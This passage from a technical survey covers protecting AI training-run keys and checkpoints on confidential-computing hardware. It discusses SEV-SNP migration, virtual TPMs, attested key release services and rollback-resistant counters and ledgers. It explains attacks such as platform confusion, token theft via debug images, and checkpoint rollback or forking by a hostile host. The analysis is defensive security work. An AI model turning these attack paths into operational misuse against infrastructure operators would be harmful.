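AMD doesn't present this as a backup method, and it refers to each provider's seeds in the plural, so a customer should test it on two servers before relying on it. A move between processor generations might fail, because the firmware version number has a different layout on AMD's newer "Turin" chips. If the hypervisor changes the firmware version that the platform reports, the firmware deletes the loaded VLEK, and guests have no VLEK until the provider loads another.

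In the three-segment run, a VLEK-rooted key would let server 3 recover the run signing key without anyone having prepared that server in advance, which most of the enclave designs could not do. Server 2 could seal the signing key under the VLEK, the owner's key and its security version number. After the crash, server 3 could start the patched software, request a key for the old version number and open the sealed copy.

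But the operator could do the same on a server the customer doesn't know about. A VCEK-rooted key would prevent this. The customer also has to trust AMD more, because whoever holds the seed can compute the VLEK.

### The migration agent supplies the VMRK

A migration agent is a separate SEV-SNP guest that controls where another guest may move. It resembles Intel's Migration TD. One agent can serve many guests, but each guest can have only one agent. When a guest launches, the host binds the agent to it, and the agent generates the guest's VMRK and sends it to the firmware.

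The agent belongs to the guest's TCB. During a move it receives the guest's context, less than 1 KB of data that includes the VMRK, the key for the swapped-out memory, and the keys the guest uses to communicate with the firmware. An agent that leaked the context would expose the entire VM. The guest's attestation therefore contains the agent's report ID, a number that identifies one running guest. AMD tells verifiers to check the agent's own attestation as well.

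AMD does not specify which destinations an agent should accept, how two agents should authenticate each other, or how they should send the context over the network. In the older SEV and SEV-ES designs, the source machine's firmware authenticated the destination's firmware before sending anything. SEV-SNP leaves these choices to the agent's developer, who has more freedom but can also make more mistakes.

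The specification doesn't require the agent to generate a new VMRK for every launch, so an agent could in principle store a VMRK and give it to a replacement VM after a crash. The agent would then be acting as a key service and would need its own way to survive the loss of its server.

### Moving the guest in encrypted pages

The host prepares a move by swapping the guest's memory out, which means that the firmware encrypts each page and the host stores the ciphertext outside the guest. The firmware uses an offline encryption key (OEK), which differs from the key that protects the guest's memory while it runs. If an SEV-SNP version of the coordinator moved from server 4 to server 5, the steps would be:

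1. The host asks the firmware to swap out every page. For each one, the firmware encrypts the contents under the OEK and writes a metadata entry with the page's address, permissions and authentication tag.
2. The host then swaps out the pages that contain these entries, which produces fewer entries, and repeats this until one entry remains. The firmware keeps that entry in the guest's context.
3. The host asks the migration agent to export the context. The firmware checks that the agent belongs to this guest, hands over the context and prevents the guest from running on server 4 again.
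4. The agent sends the context to an agent on server 5 by a method of its own.
5. The second agent passes the context to server 5's firmware, which gives the guest a new report ID and binds it to the second agent.
6. The host swaps the pages back in. The firmware checks each one against its metadata entry and re-encrypts it under a new memory key.

A metadata entry takes 64 bytes, so a 4 KB page holds 64 of them. The coordinator's 16 GB of memory is about 4.2 million pages, and their entries fill 65,536 metadata pages. The entries for those metadata pages fill another 1,024 pages, whose entries fill 16, whose entries fit in one. The entry for that last page goes into the context and indirectly authenticates all the pages below it. If the host substitutes an old copy of any page, the tag will not match. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP states the general rule that a guest reading a private page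 must see the last value it wrote there or get an exception, even after a swap or a migration.

The tree ties the memory to the context, but the context could be old. An agent could keep a copy of the context and pages and restore the guest from them later, or send the context to two servers and start two copies. TDX modules enforce a start token and an abort token to prevent a second copy. AMD's firmware disables the guest on the source machine but otherwise relies on the agents not to restore old copies or start duplicates.

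This procedure is also slow for a live move. All the guest's memory has to be moved out before the export, and the guest cannot use a page while it is out. Over the link in the earlier example, the coordinator could stall for much of the 8-second transfer.

AMD's guest-assisted migration is meant to be faster. The owner includes a small migration program in the guest's launch image, and the firmware measures it separately. The destination server launches only this program, and its firmware checks that the measurement matches the one in the incoming context. The program then rebuilds the guest from memory that the source guest sends while still running. A guest without a migration agent can export itself this way.

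Guest-assisted migration weakens the protection against forks, because the firmware allows the source to keep running after the export. AMD expects the migration program to stop the source once the move is complete. A bug in that program could leave two coordinators with the same signing key.

Some customers may want to forbid swapping. Asad and colleagues describe a newer policy setting, PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, which blocks the hypervisor's commands for relocating pages. AMD added it after researchers used page relocation to infer guest data from changes in the ciphertext. If the setting also covers swap-out, as its name suggests, it prevents the six-step procedure above.

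### What a formal analysis proved, and what it broke

Paradžik and colleagues built a model of SEV-SNP's software interface in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and produces a proof if none exists. The model treats the cryptography as perfect and gives the attacker control of the hypervisor and every message. It covers launch, attestation, key derivation, page swapping and migration. In the March 2024 version, Tamarin checked 96 properties in about eight hours and proved all but five of the 36 that were security properties.

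Every secrecy property held, including the secrecy of derived keys. However, a key derived from the VMRK stays secret only if the VMRK itself, the guest's communication key, the OEK and the communication keys of both migration agents all stay secret. The proof also shows that a host cannot make the firmware give one VMRK to two guests by replaying the agent's message. The host also cannot make an honest guest reuse a nonce with the same key, however often it swaps the guest out and in.

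Removing either of two safeguards from the model let the host roll the guest back to an old state and make it repeat a nonce. The first is the tag check at swap-in. The second is replay protection for messages between migration agents, without which the host could import one context more than once. The main model assumes that the channel between agents is secret and prevents replay. AMD leaves that channel to the agent's author, so the proofs apply only to agents whose channel meets both conditions.

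All five failures involved guests with a migration agent, while the corresponding properties for guests without one held. The cause is that messages between the guest and the firmware do not identify the platform. The keys and message counters for this channel move with the guest, so a message from the old server still works on the new one. Suppose server 4 has firmware with a known flaw and server 5 has the patch:

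1. On server 4, the coordinator requests an attestation with a hash of the run's public key in the user-data field.
2. The host holds the encrypted request back and migrates the coordinator to server 5.
3. The host gives the old request to server 5's firmware, which accepts it and signs an attestation for server 5.
4. A verifier concludes that the coordinator was on the patched server when it made the request.

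The host can also hold back a reply from server 4 and deliver it after the move. Paradžik and colleagues call these platform confusion attacks. They believe the attacks are consistent with AMD's specification and published firmware code, but did not test them on hardware.

A provider could carry out a simpler deception, without delaying messages, by running the coordinator on the flawed server and moving it briefly to the patched one whenever someone asks for an attestation. Each attestation would be genuine, but the signing key would spend nearly all its time on a server from which an attacker might extract it. Changing the communication keys at each move would not prevent this. Paradžik and colleagues also considered changing them impractical, because the firmware would have to edit the guest's memory while the guest keeps running.

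One proposal is to add a bit to the guest's context and its attestation. The bit would be 0 at launch, and the firmware would set it to 1 when importing a guest whose recorded firmware version is newer than its own. If the guest moved to a server with older, flawed firmware and then returned to a patched one, the bit would stay at 1. Moving between servers with equally new firmware would not change the bit, so a verifier could use it to detect downgrades but not to count migrations.

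AMD's January 2025 specification, published ten months after the analysis, has no such bit. Asad and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that version 5 of the attestation report adds lists of the security mitigations active at launch and at the time of the report. The fields they list don't include a migration flag either. The report does have a launch version field, but AMD defines it as the firmware version when the guest was launched or imported. After a move to a patched server, this field no longer shows that the coordinator generated its key on a flawed one.

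The firmware generates a new report ID each time it imports a guest, so a verifier that kept an earlier attestation can detect the change. A new ID means that the guest either moved or restarted, so an unplanned change needs an explanation. As with TDX, the verifier still can't tell where the guest was between attestations. A guest's launch policy can also set a minimum firmware interface version, which the destination enforces. This excludes very old firmware, but it may not exclude firmware that lacks a security patch, because a patch need not change the interface version.

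### Migration software for SEV-SNP

Google's live migration on N2D and C3D machines is for guests with the older SEV protection. SEV's migration design differs from SEV-SNP's, so Google's support for it does not show that SEV-SNP guests can migrate.

*SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* (Gupta, 2024) presents two AMD proposals for Linux servers. Both put a migration helper inside the guest's protected context because the host cannot read the guest's private memory. The helper is a secure VM service module (SVSM), a small trusted program that runs at privilege level 0, with more privilege than the guest's operating system. The host tracks which pages have changed, and the SVSM packages them for transfer.

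| | Mirror VM | Shadow vCPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the helper runs | A temporary second VM that shares the guest's memory | Extra virtual processors in the guest itself |
| Main advantage | Separate accounting for the provider, and easy scaling | No second VM for Linux to manage |
| Finished in 2024 | The code that runs QEMU's migration threads as virtual processors | The same code |
| Missing in 2024 | A way for two VMs to share the guest's private memory | Non-overlapping processor IDs |

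The obstacle to the mirror VM was that guest_memfd, the Linux interface that manages a confidential guest's private memory, tied each block of memory to a single VM. Both proposals also needed common interfaces for attesting the destination, protecting the integrity of the transfer, and moving memory before or after the switch. These gaps cover most of what a secure migration requires, so Gupta's slides describe a development plan, not a product. A customer in late 2026 should assume that an SEV-SNP guest will have to stop and restart unless the provider documents migration for that machine type.

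### Keeping the signing key in a virtual TPM

A TPM generates keys and signs with them without revealing the private keys. It also has platform configuration registers (PCRs), which accumulate hashes of the software a machine loads, and it can sign their values in a statement called a quote. A virtual TPM can do the same in software inside a confidential VM, and its registers, unlike the launch measurement, can record events after boot. *PS-UIE* (2026) uses a virtual TPM's registers and quotes to give verifiers evidence about the programs running in an SEV-SNP guest.

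On SEV-SNP, the virtual TPM can run in the SVSM, out of reach of the guest's operating system. If the run signing key is kept there, an attacker who breaks into the coordinator's Linux kernel can request signatures during the break-in but cannot copy the key. Keeping the key in the training program's memory would let the attacker copy it and continue signing after the break-in ends.

Two rules in the firmware's interface keep the SVSM's secrets from the operating system. As Asad and colleagues explain, each privilege level has its own key for communicating with the firmware, and the SVSM erases the level 0 key from the shared page at startup, so the operating system cannot impersonate the SVSM. AMD's firmware also will not derive a key for a more privileged level than the requester's. The SVSM can therefore seal the TPM's state under a key derived for level 0, which the operating system cannot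 obtain.

The host can still block a signature by never running the SVSM. The operating system can detect this because it sets a flag with each request, and the SVSM clears the flag when it finishes.

A virtual TPM may start afresh at every boot or reload its earlier state.

| | New TPM at each boot | Persistent TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Internal secrets | Newly generated | Loaded from an encrypted file |
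| Run signing key | Lost, unless the job imports it from elsewhere | Returns with the state |
| Counters | Start again | Return at the value in the file |
| Main risk | Any restart destroys the keys | The host can supply an old or duplicate file |

A TPM that starts fresh suits a job that creates a new signing key for each segment. It leaves no secret state on the operator's storage, and the SVSM can bind the new TPM's public key to the hardware by putting the key's hash in an attestation. But this kind of TPM cannot carry one run signing key from segment A to segment B.

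COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source SVSM, began with a TPM of this kind. Its developers have since worked on persistent state, which the SVSM would decrypt only after a remote server had checked the SVSM's attestation and released the key. The new host would then not need the old host's chip, but the remote server would have to be available at every boot.

Azure gives each confidential VM its own virtual TPM, which runs in a Microsoft-supplied layer inside the VM. By default, Azure saves the TPM's state in an encrypted file that belongs to the VM, though customers can turn this off with the NonPersistedTPM setting. A stopped VM may restart on a different host, and its TPM keys still work there, so the key that protects the saved state cannot depend on one host's chip.

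The virtual TPM's state lasts only as long as the VM, even if the training run continues on another one. If Azure takes back a spot machine and deletes the VM, the replacement gets a new TPM without the old signing key. The customer also has to trust Microsoft's layer and key infrastructure to restore the state only for the right VM.

In general, anyone who can obtain the key to the state file can restore the TPM. If the SVSM sealed the file under a VCEK-rooted key, only the old chip can open it. If the key is VLEK-rooted, another server from the same provider should be able to open it. If the key is VMRK-rooted, the migration agent controls which hosts can open it.

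None of these keys shows whether the virtual TPM's state file is the latest one. A hardware TPM keeps its counters inside the chip, but a persistent virtual TPM reads them from this file, which the host supplies. If the host restores the file from step 40,000, the counters also return to their values at that step. If the host gives the same file to two servers, both virtual TPMs can sign with the run signing key.

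## How does a key service give a replacement machine the old keys?

A new server can use a virtual TPM's saved state or a checkpoint only if it can get the key that decrypts it. A key service keeps these long-lived keys outside the job and releases them to any TEE whose attestation satisfies a policy. This does not need the old server, so a replacement can recover the keys after a crash, whereas a migration protocol would stall waiting for the old server to reply.

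In the checkpoint design described earlier, the key service needs to store only one 32-byte wrapping key, which decrypts the data key of every checkpoint. The 980 GB of training state goes straight from storage to the new server.

### Recovering segment B's checkpoint

Server 2 has crashed at step 52,700, and the newest complete checkpoint is from step 52,000. The customer put the wrapping key in the service before the run began, and segments A and B fetched it from there when they started. Server 3 does the same:

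1. The confidential VM on server 3 starts the training software and asks for the run's wrapping key.
2. The service replies with a nonce.
3. The VM generates a temporary key pair. It puts a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key into the user-data field of its CPU attestation, and collects attestations from its eight GPUs with the same nonce.
4. A verifier, which may be part of the service or separate from it, checks the signatures and compares the measurements and firmware versions with reference values, the values that the customer expects.
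5. The service applies the policy for this particular key to the verifier's results.
6. If they pass, the service encrypts the wrapping key to the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The VM decrypts the wrapping key, checks the signed manifest for step 52,000, unwraps the data key and loads the checkpoint.

The host carries all these messages but never has the temporary private key, so it cannot read the reply.

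The VM must also verify that it has reached the right service. At the start of a run, an impostor could supply its own wrapping key, and the job would then encrypt every checkpoint under a key the attacker knows. *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification for an open-source key service called Trustee, therefore requires HTTPS as well as encryption to the TEE's key. It does not specify how the VM gets the service's public key. The key is safest in the measured image, where the host cannot replace it unnoticed.

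GPU evidence is weak without CPU evidence because a GPU's attestation can show that the device is genuine and in confidential mode, but not that it is the one attached to the VM. The verifier relies on the measured software in the VM to collect the evidence from the right device. Intel (June 2026) describes a combined check of a confidential VM and one or more H100 or B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a check on the requester's identity before the service releases a key.

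### What the policy can test

Azure's Secure Key Release exports a key from Key Vault, Microsoft's key store, to a confidential VM. Google's Confidential Space runs a container in a hardened confidential VM, where the container can use Cloud KMS, Google's key management service, to decrypt data. Trustee, from the Confidential Containers project, is software that customers run themselves.

| | Azure Secure Key Release | Confidential Space with Cloud KMS | Trustee |
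|---|---|---|---|
| What server 3 would receive | The wrapping key, encrypted to a temporary key | The data key; the wrapping key stays in Cloud KMS | The wrapping key, encrypted to a temporary key |
| How a policy can identify the training program | No claim in Microsoft's example names it | Container digest or signature | Reference values and measured configuration |
| GPU evidence | None in Microsoft's example | One H100 | A separate GPU policy |
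| Who can change the policy | Key administrators, unless it is immutable | Administrators of the identity pool | Holder of the administrator key |
| Record of use | Key Vault log, if enabled | Data Access log, if enabled | The service's own logs |

Microsoft's sample policy for Azure requires that the VM run on genuine SEV-SNP hardware and be a compliant Azure confidential VM, so any program in such a VM would pass. Azure's verifier issues a signed summary, called the attestation token, that also contains the launch measurement and the VM's ID. A stricter policy could check both. For SGX enclaves, Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a rule that specifies the enclave's signer.

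Azure applies these conditions in addition to ordinary access control. In Microsoft's sample, the VM has its own account in Azure's identity system, and the customer gives that account permission only to release keys. If Azure deletes segment B's VM, the replacement gets a different account, which the customer has to authorise before the job can resume. Sharing one account among several VMs avoids this delay but lets more machines request the key.

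The Azure attestation token stays valid for eight hours, and Microsoft's sample script requests it without a nonce. A stolen token is not enough to read the key, because Key Vault encrypts the key so that only a temporary key held by the VM can decrypt it. The long lifetime matters more when a flaw becomes public, because a VM that attested an hour earlier could still collect keys for another seven hours.

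Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which comparisons a policy can make. According to the instructions for confidential VMs, only "equals" works, but *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* also lists operators such as "greater" and "less". A customer who wants to accept every security version above a certain number should test that rule before relying on it.

A policy for Confidential Space can be much more specific about the program. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the container's digest, its arguments and environment variables, the project and zone, and the VM's instance ID, so the customer could require one build of the training software with one configuration. The GPU claims cover only a single H100, and the claim that confidential mode is on attests only the GPU driver, not the whole device. This system does not support Server 3, which has eight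 GPUs.

Omitting one requirement from such a policy can defeat its other checks. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a review for Google, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) examined a setup in which Intel verifies the attestation and Amazon holds the keys. They found no major vulnerability in the design. But a policy that doesn't require the "STABLE" attribute would also accept a debug version of Confidential Space, which allows remote login. An attacker could log in, copy the attestation token and present it from their own machine. The reviewers found no existing control against omitting this requirement.

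The theft works because the token alone is enough to get the keys. A key holder outside Google Cloud can avoid this by requiring a token with its own nonces. A nonce can be up to 88 bytes long, enough to hold the SHA-256 hash of a temporary public key, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The key holder can then encrypt its reply to that key, as Azure and Trustee do.

Trustee has the most flexible policies of these systems. An attestation policy defines how the verifier evaluates the hardware evidence, and a resource policy determines which secrets to release based on the result. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, last modified in February 2026, the resource policy can apply different rules to different secrets. For example, a customer could release the checkpoint key to any approved training build but the run signing key only to the coordinator. A policy can also check init-data,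 a configuration document that the host supplies at boot and whose hash appears in the attestation. The customer could include the run's name in this document.

Trustee's default resource policy is too loose for a training run because it releases secrets to any real TEE, whatever software is inside. A cloud operator could start its own program in a genuine confidential VM, ask for the wrapping key and read every checkpoint. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a packaged version with two profiles. "Permissive" allows all requests and is meant for testing, while "Restricted" enforces specific access rules. The list of reference values starts empty, so the customer has to generate the expected measurements first.

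Red Hat's version of Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online verification service by default. If that service is unreachable, a policy that requires valid GPU evidence will block the restart even when Trustee is working. A separate Red Hat product, OpenShift Sandboxed Containers, runs the confidential containers. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the confidential GPU features in version 1.12 of that product as a technology preview, so customers should not assume production support.

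### Who can change the policy, and what the logs show

Anyone who can rewrite a key's release policy can usually get the key by approving a program that prints it. *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, part of the reference for Azure's programming tools, describes an "immutable" setting that lets a customer prevent this, because nobody can change the policy once the setting is on. Microsoft's sample leaves the setting off. An immutable policy that names one exact measurement would deny the key to segment C, because its software has changed.

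With Google's system, the customer has to guard two sets of permissions. Administrators of the workload identity pool set the conditions that Google applies to the token. Administrators of the Cloud KMS key decide which identities may use the key. They could let an ordinary account decrypt without any attestation, and someone reviewing only the attestation policy would not see this.

Anyone who holds Trustee's administrator key can change its policy. On a Red Hat cluster, an administrator can also edit the policy with a single command. The service's code can change too. NVIDIA's *Attestation* warns that the standard setup file for Trustee version 0.21.0 fetches the latest images instead of the ones for that version, and it lists the exact builds to use. A customer who ignores this may get different key service code the next time the setup downloads images.

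Azure logs requests only if the customer turns logging on. According to Microsoft, the logs record each request's time, operation, and result, along with the caller's identity and IP address. They arrive within ten minutes in a storage account that the customer controls and can delete from. Microsoft warns that without these logs, it is difficult to tell whether anyone has accessed a key. Google Cloud records decryptions in its Data Access logs, which are off by default for Cloud KMS. Trustee writes messages to its containers' logs, so the operator has to copy them elsewhere to keep them long term.

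These logs help a customer investigate a leak, but they are weaker evidence for a regulator because the developer under suspicion may be able to delete them.

### Why the same policy serves two machines

Suppose that server 2 did not crash at step 52,700 but lost its network connection. The customer starts server 3, which attests and receives the keys. Server 2 then reconnects and asks for them again. If the policy checks only the measurement, the service computes

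release = policy( measurement )

for both machines. They run the same image, so the input is the same and so is the answer. The nonce and the temporary key differ, but they show only that each request is fresh. Server 2 may not even need to ask, since its keys are still in memory.

Adding the VM's ID to the policy helps only partly. Azure and Google both include the ID in their tokens, so a customer could admit only server 2. But server 3 has a different ID, so someone has to change the policy before server 3 can take over. That person has to decide whether server 2 has really stopped, with no more evidence than a migration protocol would have. Removing server 2 from the policy also doesn't erase the keys from its memory.

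A run name in Trustee's init-data identifies the run but not the machine, because the host can start two VMs with the same init-data. Ensuring that only one VM holds the keys requires a record of earlier key releases and a way to make the earlier holder stop. A rule that checks only one attestation can't provide either of these.

### A second holder of the signing key can sign as the run

A second machine with the checkpoint key can read the model's weights and optimizer state, but it can't make a false checkpoint that the job would accept, because the manifest must also be signed with the run signing key. A second machine with the signing key can sign that manifest. It can also sign records of training that never happened, and an outsider couldn't tell them from genuine ones by checking the signature.

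A leaked signing key also does damage further back in the run than a leaked checkpoint key. If the checkpoint key leaks, the customer can use a new key for later checkpoints, although the attacker can still read any old checkpoints they have copied. If the signing key leaks on day 40, the attacker can sign a record dated day 10, which puts even the early part of the run in doubt unless someone else recorded the genuine signatures as the job made them.

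The checkpoint key and the signing key should have separate policies, because every GPU server in the run may need the checkpoint key but only the coordinator needs to sign. The customer can keep the signing key inside the key service. The coordinator then attests itself, sends the service the hash of a manifest and receives a signature. A second coordinator could still get signatures for as long as the service accepts it, but it could not obtain the key itself. The service could also refuse to sign two different manifests for step 54,000, if its developer programs it to record what it has signed for each step.

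When the key service does the signing, every checkpoint depends on a working connection to it. If the service releases the signing key to the machine, an outage blocks only restarts, because a running segment already has the key in memory. The same applies to the wrapping key, so a job that uses Cloud KMS to wrap each new data key cannot complete a checkpoint while Cloud KMS is down.

A verifier should also check where the signing key came from. If the developer generated it on a laptop and uploaded it, a copy may exist outside any TEE. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes how to check that a key originated inside a hardware security module (HSM). However, Secure Key Release works only with keys marked as exportable, which are meant to leave the module. Key attestation can establish where such a key originated, but not how many machines have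 received it.

### Who guards the key service?

A company that distrusts its cloud provider can run Trustee on its own premises, where the provider cannot change the policy or read the stored keys. This does not help a regulator who distrusts the company, because the company could release the signing key to any machine it chooses.

Storing the keys outside the service that releases them gives some protection against break-ins. NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes a setup in which Trustee checks the attestation and HashiCorp Vault stores the secrets. A thief who copies Trustee's disk would not find the secrets there. But Trustee must be able to fetch the secrets it releases, so an attacker who controls the running Trustee program can fetch them too.

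An HSM makes it very hard to steal a key from the service's memory or disk, but it still carries out authorised commands, and a false attestation result can lead to such a command. The verifier therefore needs protection too. According to Microsoft, Azure's verifier checks evidence, evaluates policies and signs tokens inside an SGX enclave to prevent Microsoft from interfering.

Dividing the work among companies is another safeguard. In the setup that Pey and colleagues reviewed, an attacker inside Intel's verification service would also need an accomplice inside Google to get at the data. But an attacker who compromised the key store, Amazon's key management service, could do so without help from inside either company.

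A key service can also run in a TEE, so that its operator can stop it but cannot read its keys or bypass the rules in its code. Before depositing a key, anyone can ask the service for an attestation. Calimero Network's *Attestation Flow* describes a small service of this kind that returns a fresh TDX attestation to any caller who sends a nonce. A public web page passes the attestation to Intel's verifier for an independent check.

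Calimero's service runs on dstack, open-source software for running containers in confidential VMs. The dstack project has its own key service, which also runs in a TEE. It can keep the list of approved programs in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain. Anyone can then see changes to the list, but whoever controls the contract can still approve a malicious program.

Google's confidential federated compute instead cryptographically ties each upload from a phone to an access policy, so an administrator cannot loosen the rules later for data already sent. The phones contribute encrypted data to joint statistics or model training, and a key service in TEEs releases the decryption keys only to approved programs. A training job could borrow this idea by including a hash of the release policy when it wraps a data key. The service would refuse to unwrap the data key under any other policy.

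### How the service survives its own restarts

Like the training job, a key service in a TEE loses the contents of its memory when its machine stops. It could seal its keys to the local processor, but they would be lost if that processor failed, so the service needs other machines, a backup, or both.

Running several copies of the key service doesn't always protect the keys. Red Hat's instructions show how to run three replicas of Trustee, which keep the service available if one process fails. But the replicas take their secrets and policies from the same cluster, so losing the cluster's storage could still mean losing the keys. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves high availability and external key storage to the operator.

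The dstack key service copies one root key between TEEs. A new instance attests itself to a running one, which checks that the new instance is approved and then sends it the root key. Each application's key comes from a calculation:

application key = KDF( root key, application identity )

The service has no growing database of keys to lose, and one surviving instance is enough to rebuild the others. But a break-in at any instance exposes every application's keys. The calculation also gives every copy of an application the same key, which would help server 3 recover but would not stop server 2 from continuing.

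Records that change, such as the current policy or the list of earlier releases, need more care than a fixed root key. If two replicas lose contact and each accepts a different change, they will later give contradictory answers. Google's key service uses Raft, a standard protocol in which a change takes effect only after a majority of replicas have recorded it. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two conflicting changes cannot both succeed. With n replicas, the majority, or quorum, is

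quorum = floor( n/2 ) + 1

With five replicas, the quorum is three, so the service keeps working after losing two. A replica that keeps its state only in memory loses its record of how it voted when it restarts. It then has to attest and join as a new member, because voting again under its old identity could allow two conflicting changes to pass.

Replication increases the number of machines that hold the key, and threshold shares avoid this. In Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two, the service picks a random number a and a prime p and hides the key K in a straight line:

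f(x) = K + a·x mod p

For example, if the key is K = 7, with a = 5 and p = 13, the line f(x) = K + ax mod p gives three machines the shares f(1) = 12, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the key f(0) = 7, but a single share is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers, and a threshold of t shares needs a polynomial of degree t − 1.

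To recover the checkpoint key this way, server 3 would attest to each share holder separately. Each holder would apply the policy and encrypt its share to server 3's temporary public key, and server 3 would combine the shares. After the initial split, no machine in the service has the whole key. For the signing key, threshold signature schemes let the holders produce a signature together without any machine assembling the key.

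Shares are also easier to keep across restarts than records that change. Each holder can seal its share to its own processor and read it back after a restart. The share doesn't change, so the host gains nothing by supplying an old copy.

A recovery key lets the customer restore the service's keys if every machine is lost at once. The customer encrypts the service's keys with a recovery public key, stores the result anywhere, and keeps the private key offline, perhaps in an HSM or split among several people. The recovery key bypasses all the policies, because whoever has the private key can decrypt the service's keys without attestation. The table compares the methods for a service with five machines.

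| Method | Machines it can lose and still work | What an attacker needs to get the key |
|---|---|---|
| Root key copied to every machine | 4 | One machine |
| Replicas that need a majority | 2 | One machine |
| Shares with a threshold of three | 2 | Three machines |
| Offline recovery key, in addition to any of these | All 5, after a manual rebuild | The recovery key and the encrypted backup |

These figures assume that machines fail independently. If all five are in one data center, its operator can switch them off together, and a single firmware flaw may expose them all. A customer who treats the host as an adversary should place the machines with more than one provider.

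For a sixty-day run, a recovery copy of the checkpoint key is worth keeping, because losing the key would make every checkpoint unreadable. The case for keeping a copy of the signing key is much weaker. If the job loses that key, training can continue under a new one, although the developer then has to convince outsiders that the new key belongs to the same run. A recovery copy would avoid this problem, but whoever held it could sign as the run from an ordinary computer.

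## How can a resumed job know its checkpoint is the latest and no copy is running?

A key service can give server 3 the right keys without protecting it from rollback or a second copy of the job. The operator can give server 3 the genuine checkpoint from step 40,000 instead of the one from step 52,000, and the older checkpoint will pass the signature and decryption checks. If server 2 is still training, its attestation is as valid as server 3's.

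Researchers use the term state continuity for the guarantee that a program resumes after an interruption in the state it was in before. *Chimera* (2026) notes that TEEs still lack this property. To get it, the job needs a record of its latest checkpoint that survives the loss of a machine and that the host cannot roll back. The record can also reveal a second copy of the job, but only if every copy must check it.

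### Counters inside the machine

The simplest record is a monotonic counter in local hardware. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that early SGX hardware included trusted counters but that TDX and AMD SEV do not. A confidential VM therefore needs a TPM, an HSM or a separate counter service.

SGX's counters were also slow and fragile. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment and reported that the memory behind the counters wears out after about 1.05 million writes, or about three days at one write every 250 milliseconds. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters, and a hostile operator could do either.

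Even a perfect local counter would be lost if server 2 were lost. Enclave migration protocols can transfer the counter's value only while the old machine still responds, so recovery from a crash needs a record on other machines.

### Counters on other machines

ROTE stores each counter in enclaves on a group of machines that assist one another. An update works as follows:

1. The application's enclave asks a helper enclave on its own machine to raise the counter.
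2. The helper signs the new value and sends it to the rest of the group. Each member stores the value and sends back an echo.
3. When enough echoes have arrived, the helper returns them. Each member checks its own echo and sends a final confirmation.
4. The application saves its state together with the new value.

After a restart, the enclave asks the group for the current value and rejects any saved state with a different one. The group needs

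n = f + 2u + 1

machines to tolerate f compromised processors and u machines that are down or unreachable. With f = 1 and u = 1, that is four machines, and each update or query needs three replies. Any two sets of three out of four share at least two machines. At most one of those is compromised, so a restarted enclave always hears from an honest machine that holds the latest value.

A counter update took 1 to 2 milliseconds when the group was on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds when it was spread over distant locations. An attacker who resets every machine in the group can still return the counters to their initial state, so the customer should spread the group over several operators despite the extra delay.

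*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about failures. Its algorithm stores data on a group of TEEs and still works if any number of them roll back over time, provided this does not happen too often. It needs neither durable storage nor hardware counters.

### A ledger that holds the checkpoint's hash

A counter gives the number of the latest checkpoint but not its contents. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes an append-only ledger that can also hold the checkpoint's hash. Ordinary cloud storage keeps the full ledger. Small trusted programs called endorsers, which run in SGX or SEV-SNP TEEs, keep in memory only the newest entry of each ledger and its position, and have no command to return to an earlier entry.

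A training job could use Nimble to save a checkpoint like this:

1. The job writes the encrypted chunks and the signed manifest to ordinary storage.
2. It signs the ledger's name, the manifest's hash and the next entry number.
3. It asks Nimble to append this record at exactly that number.
4. Each endorser checks that the number is one higher than that of its newest entry, stores the new entry and signs a receipt.
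5. The job treats the checkpoint as committed when it has receipts from a majority of the endorsers.

To resume, server 3 sends a nonce and asks for the latest entry. A majority of endorsers must sign the same entry together with the nonce, so the operator cannot replay an old answer. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one signer will have the latest entry. Server 3 then accepts only a manifest with the recorded hash, so it rejects the checkpoint from step 40,000.

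Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with a program verifier. Requests took less than 3.2 milliseconds with in-memory storage, and writes took about 30 milliseconds with Azure's table storage.

Endorsers lose their state when they restart, so if a majority fails at once, Nimble must either stop or risk accepting old data. Planned replacement is safe because the old endorsers sign their final state and erase their signing keys, and the new ones start only after checking these signed states from a majority of the old ones. A sixty-day run may well outlast some of its endorsers, so it needs a way to replace them.

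Server 3 must also connect to the right ledger. The operator has copies of every signed entry, so it could start a second Nimble service, replay the entries up to step 40,000 and direct server 3 to it. Each Nimble service has a fixed identity, a hash of its first endorsers' public keys. Server 3 should get this identity from its measured image or from the key service, never from the host. Briongos and colleagues warn that services meant to prevent clones can themselves be cloned during setup.

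### Protecting the whole disk, or relying on clients

A hash in a ledger shows that a checkpoint is old, but it cannot restore a newer one the operator has deleted. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between rollback detection, which stops a program from running on old data, and rollback resistance, which also recovers the new data.

Rollbaccine makes unmodified programs resistant to rollback by copying their disk writes to other confidential VMs. It needs f + 1 machines to survive f failures. It works below the file system and waits for the backups only when a program asks for a write to be durable. On Azure machines with SEV-SNP, it reduced throughput by 15% for PostgreSQL and by 71% for a mail-server benchmark that constantly forces data to disk. If the operator attacks all the machines at once, Rollbaccine still detects the rollback but cannot recover.

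Copying the 980 GB checkpoint over the 10 Gbit/s network in these tests would take about 13 minutes. A training job could send only occasional checkpoints to a second storage provider. The ledger's hash would let the job verify either copy.

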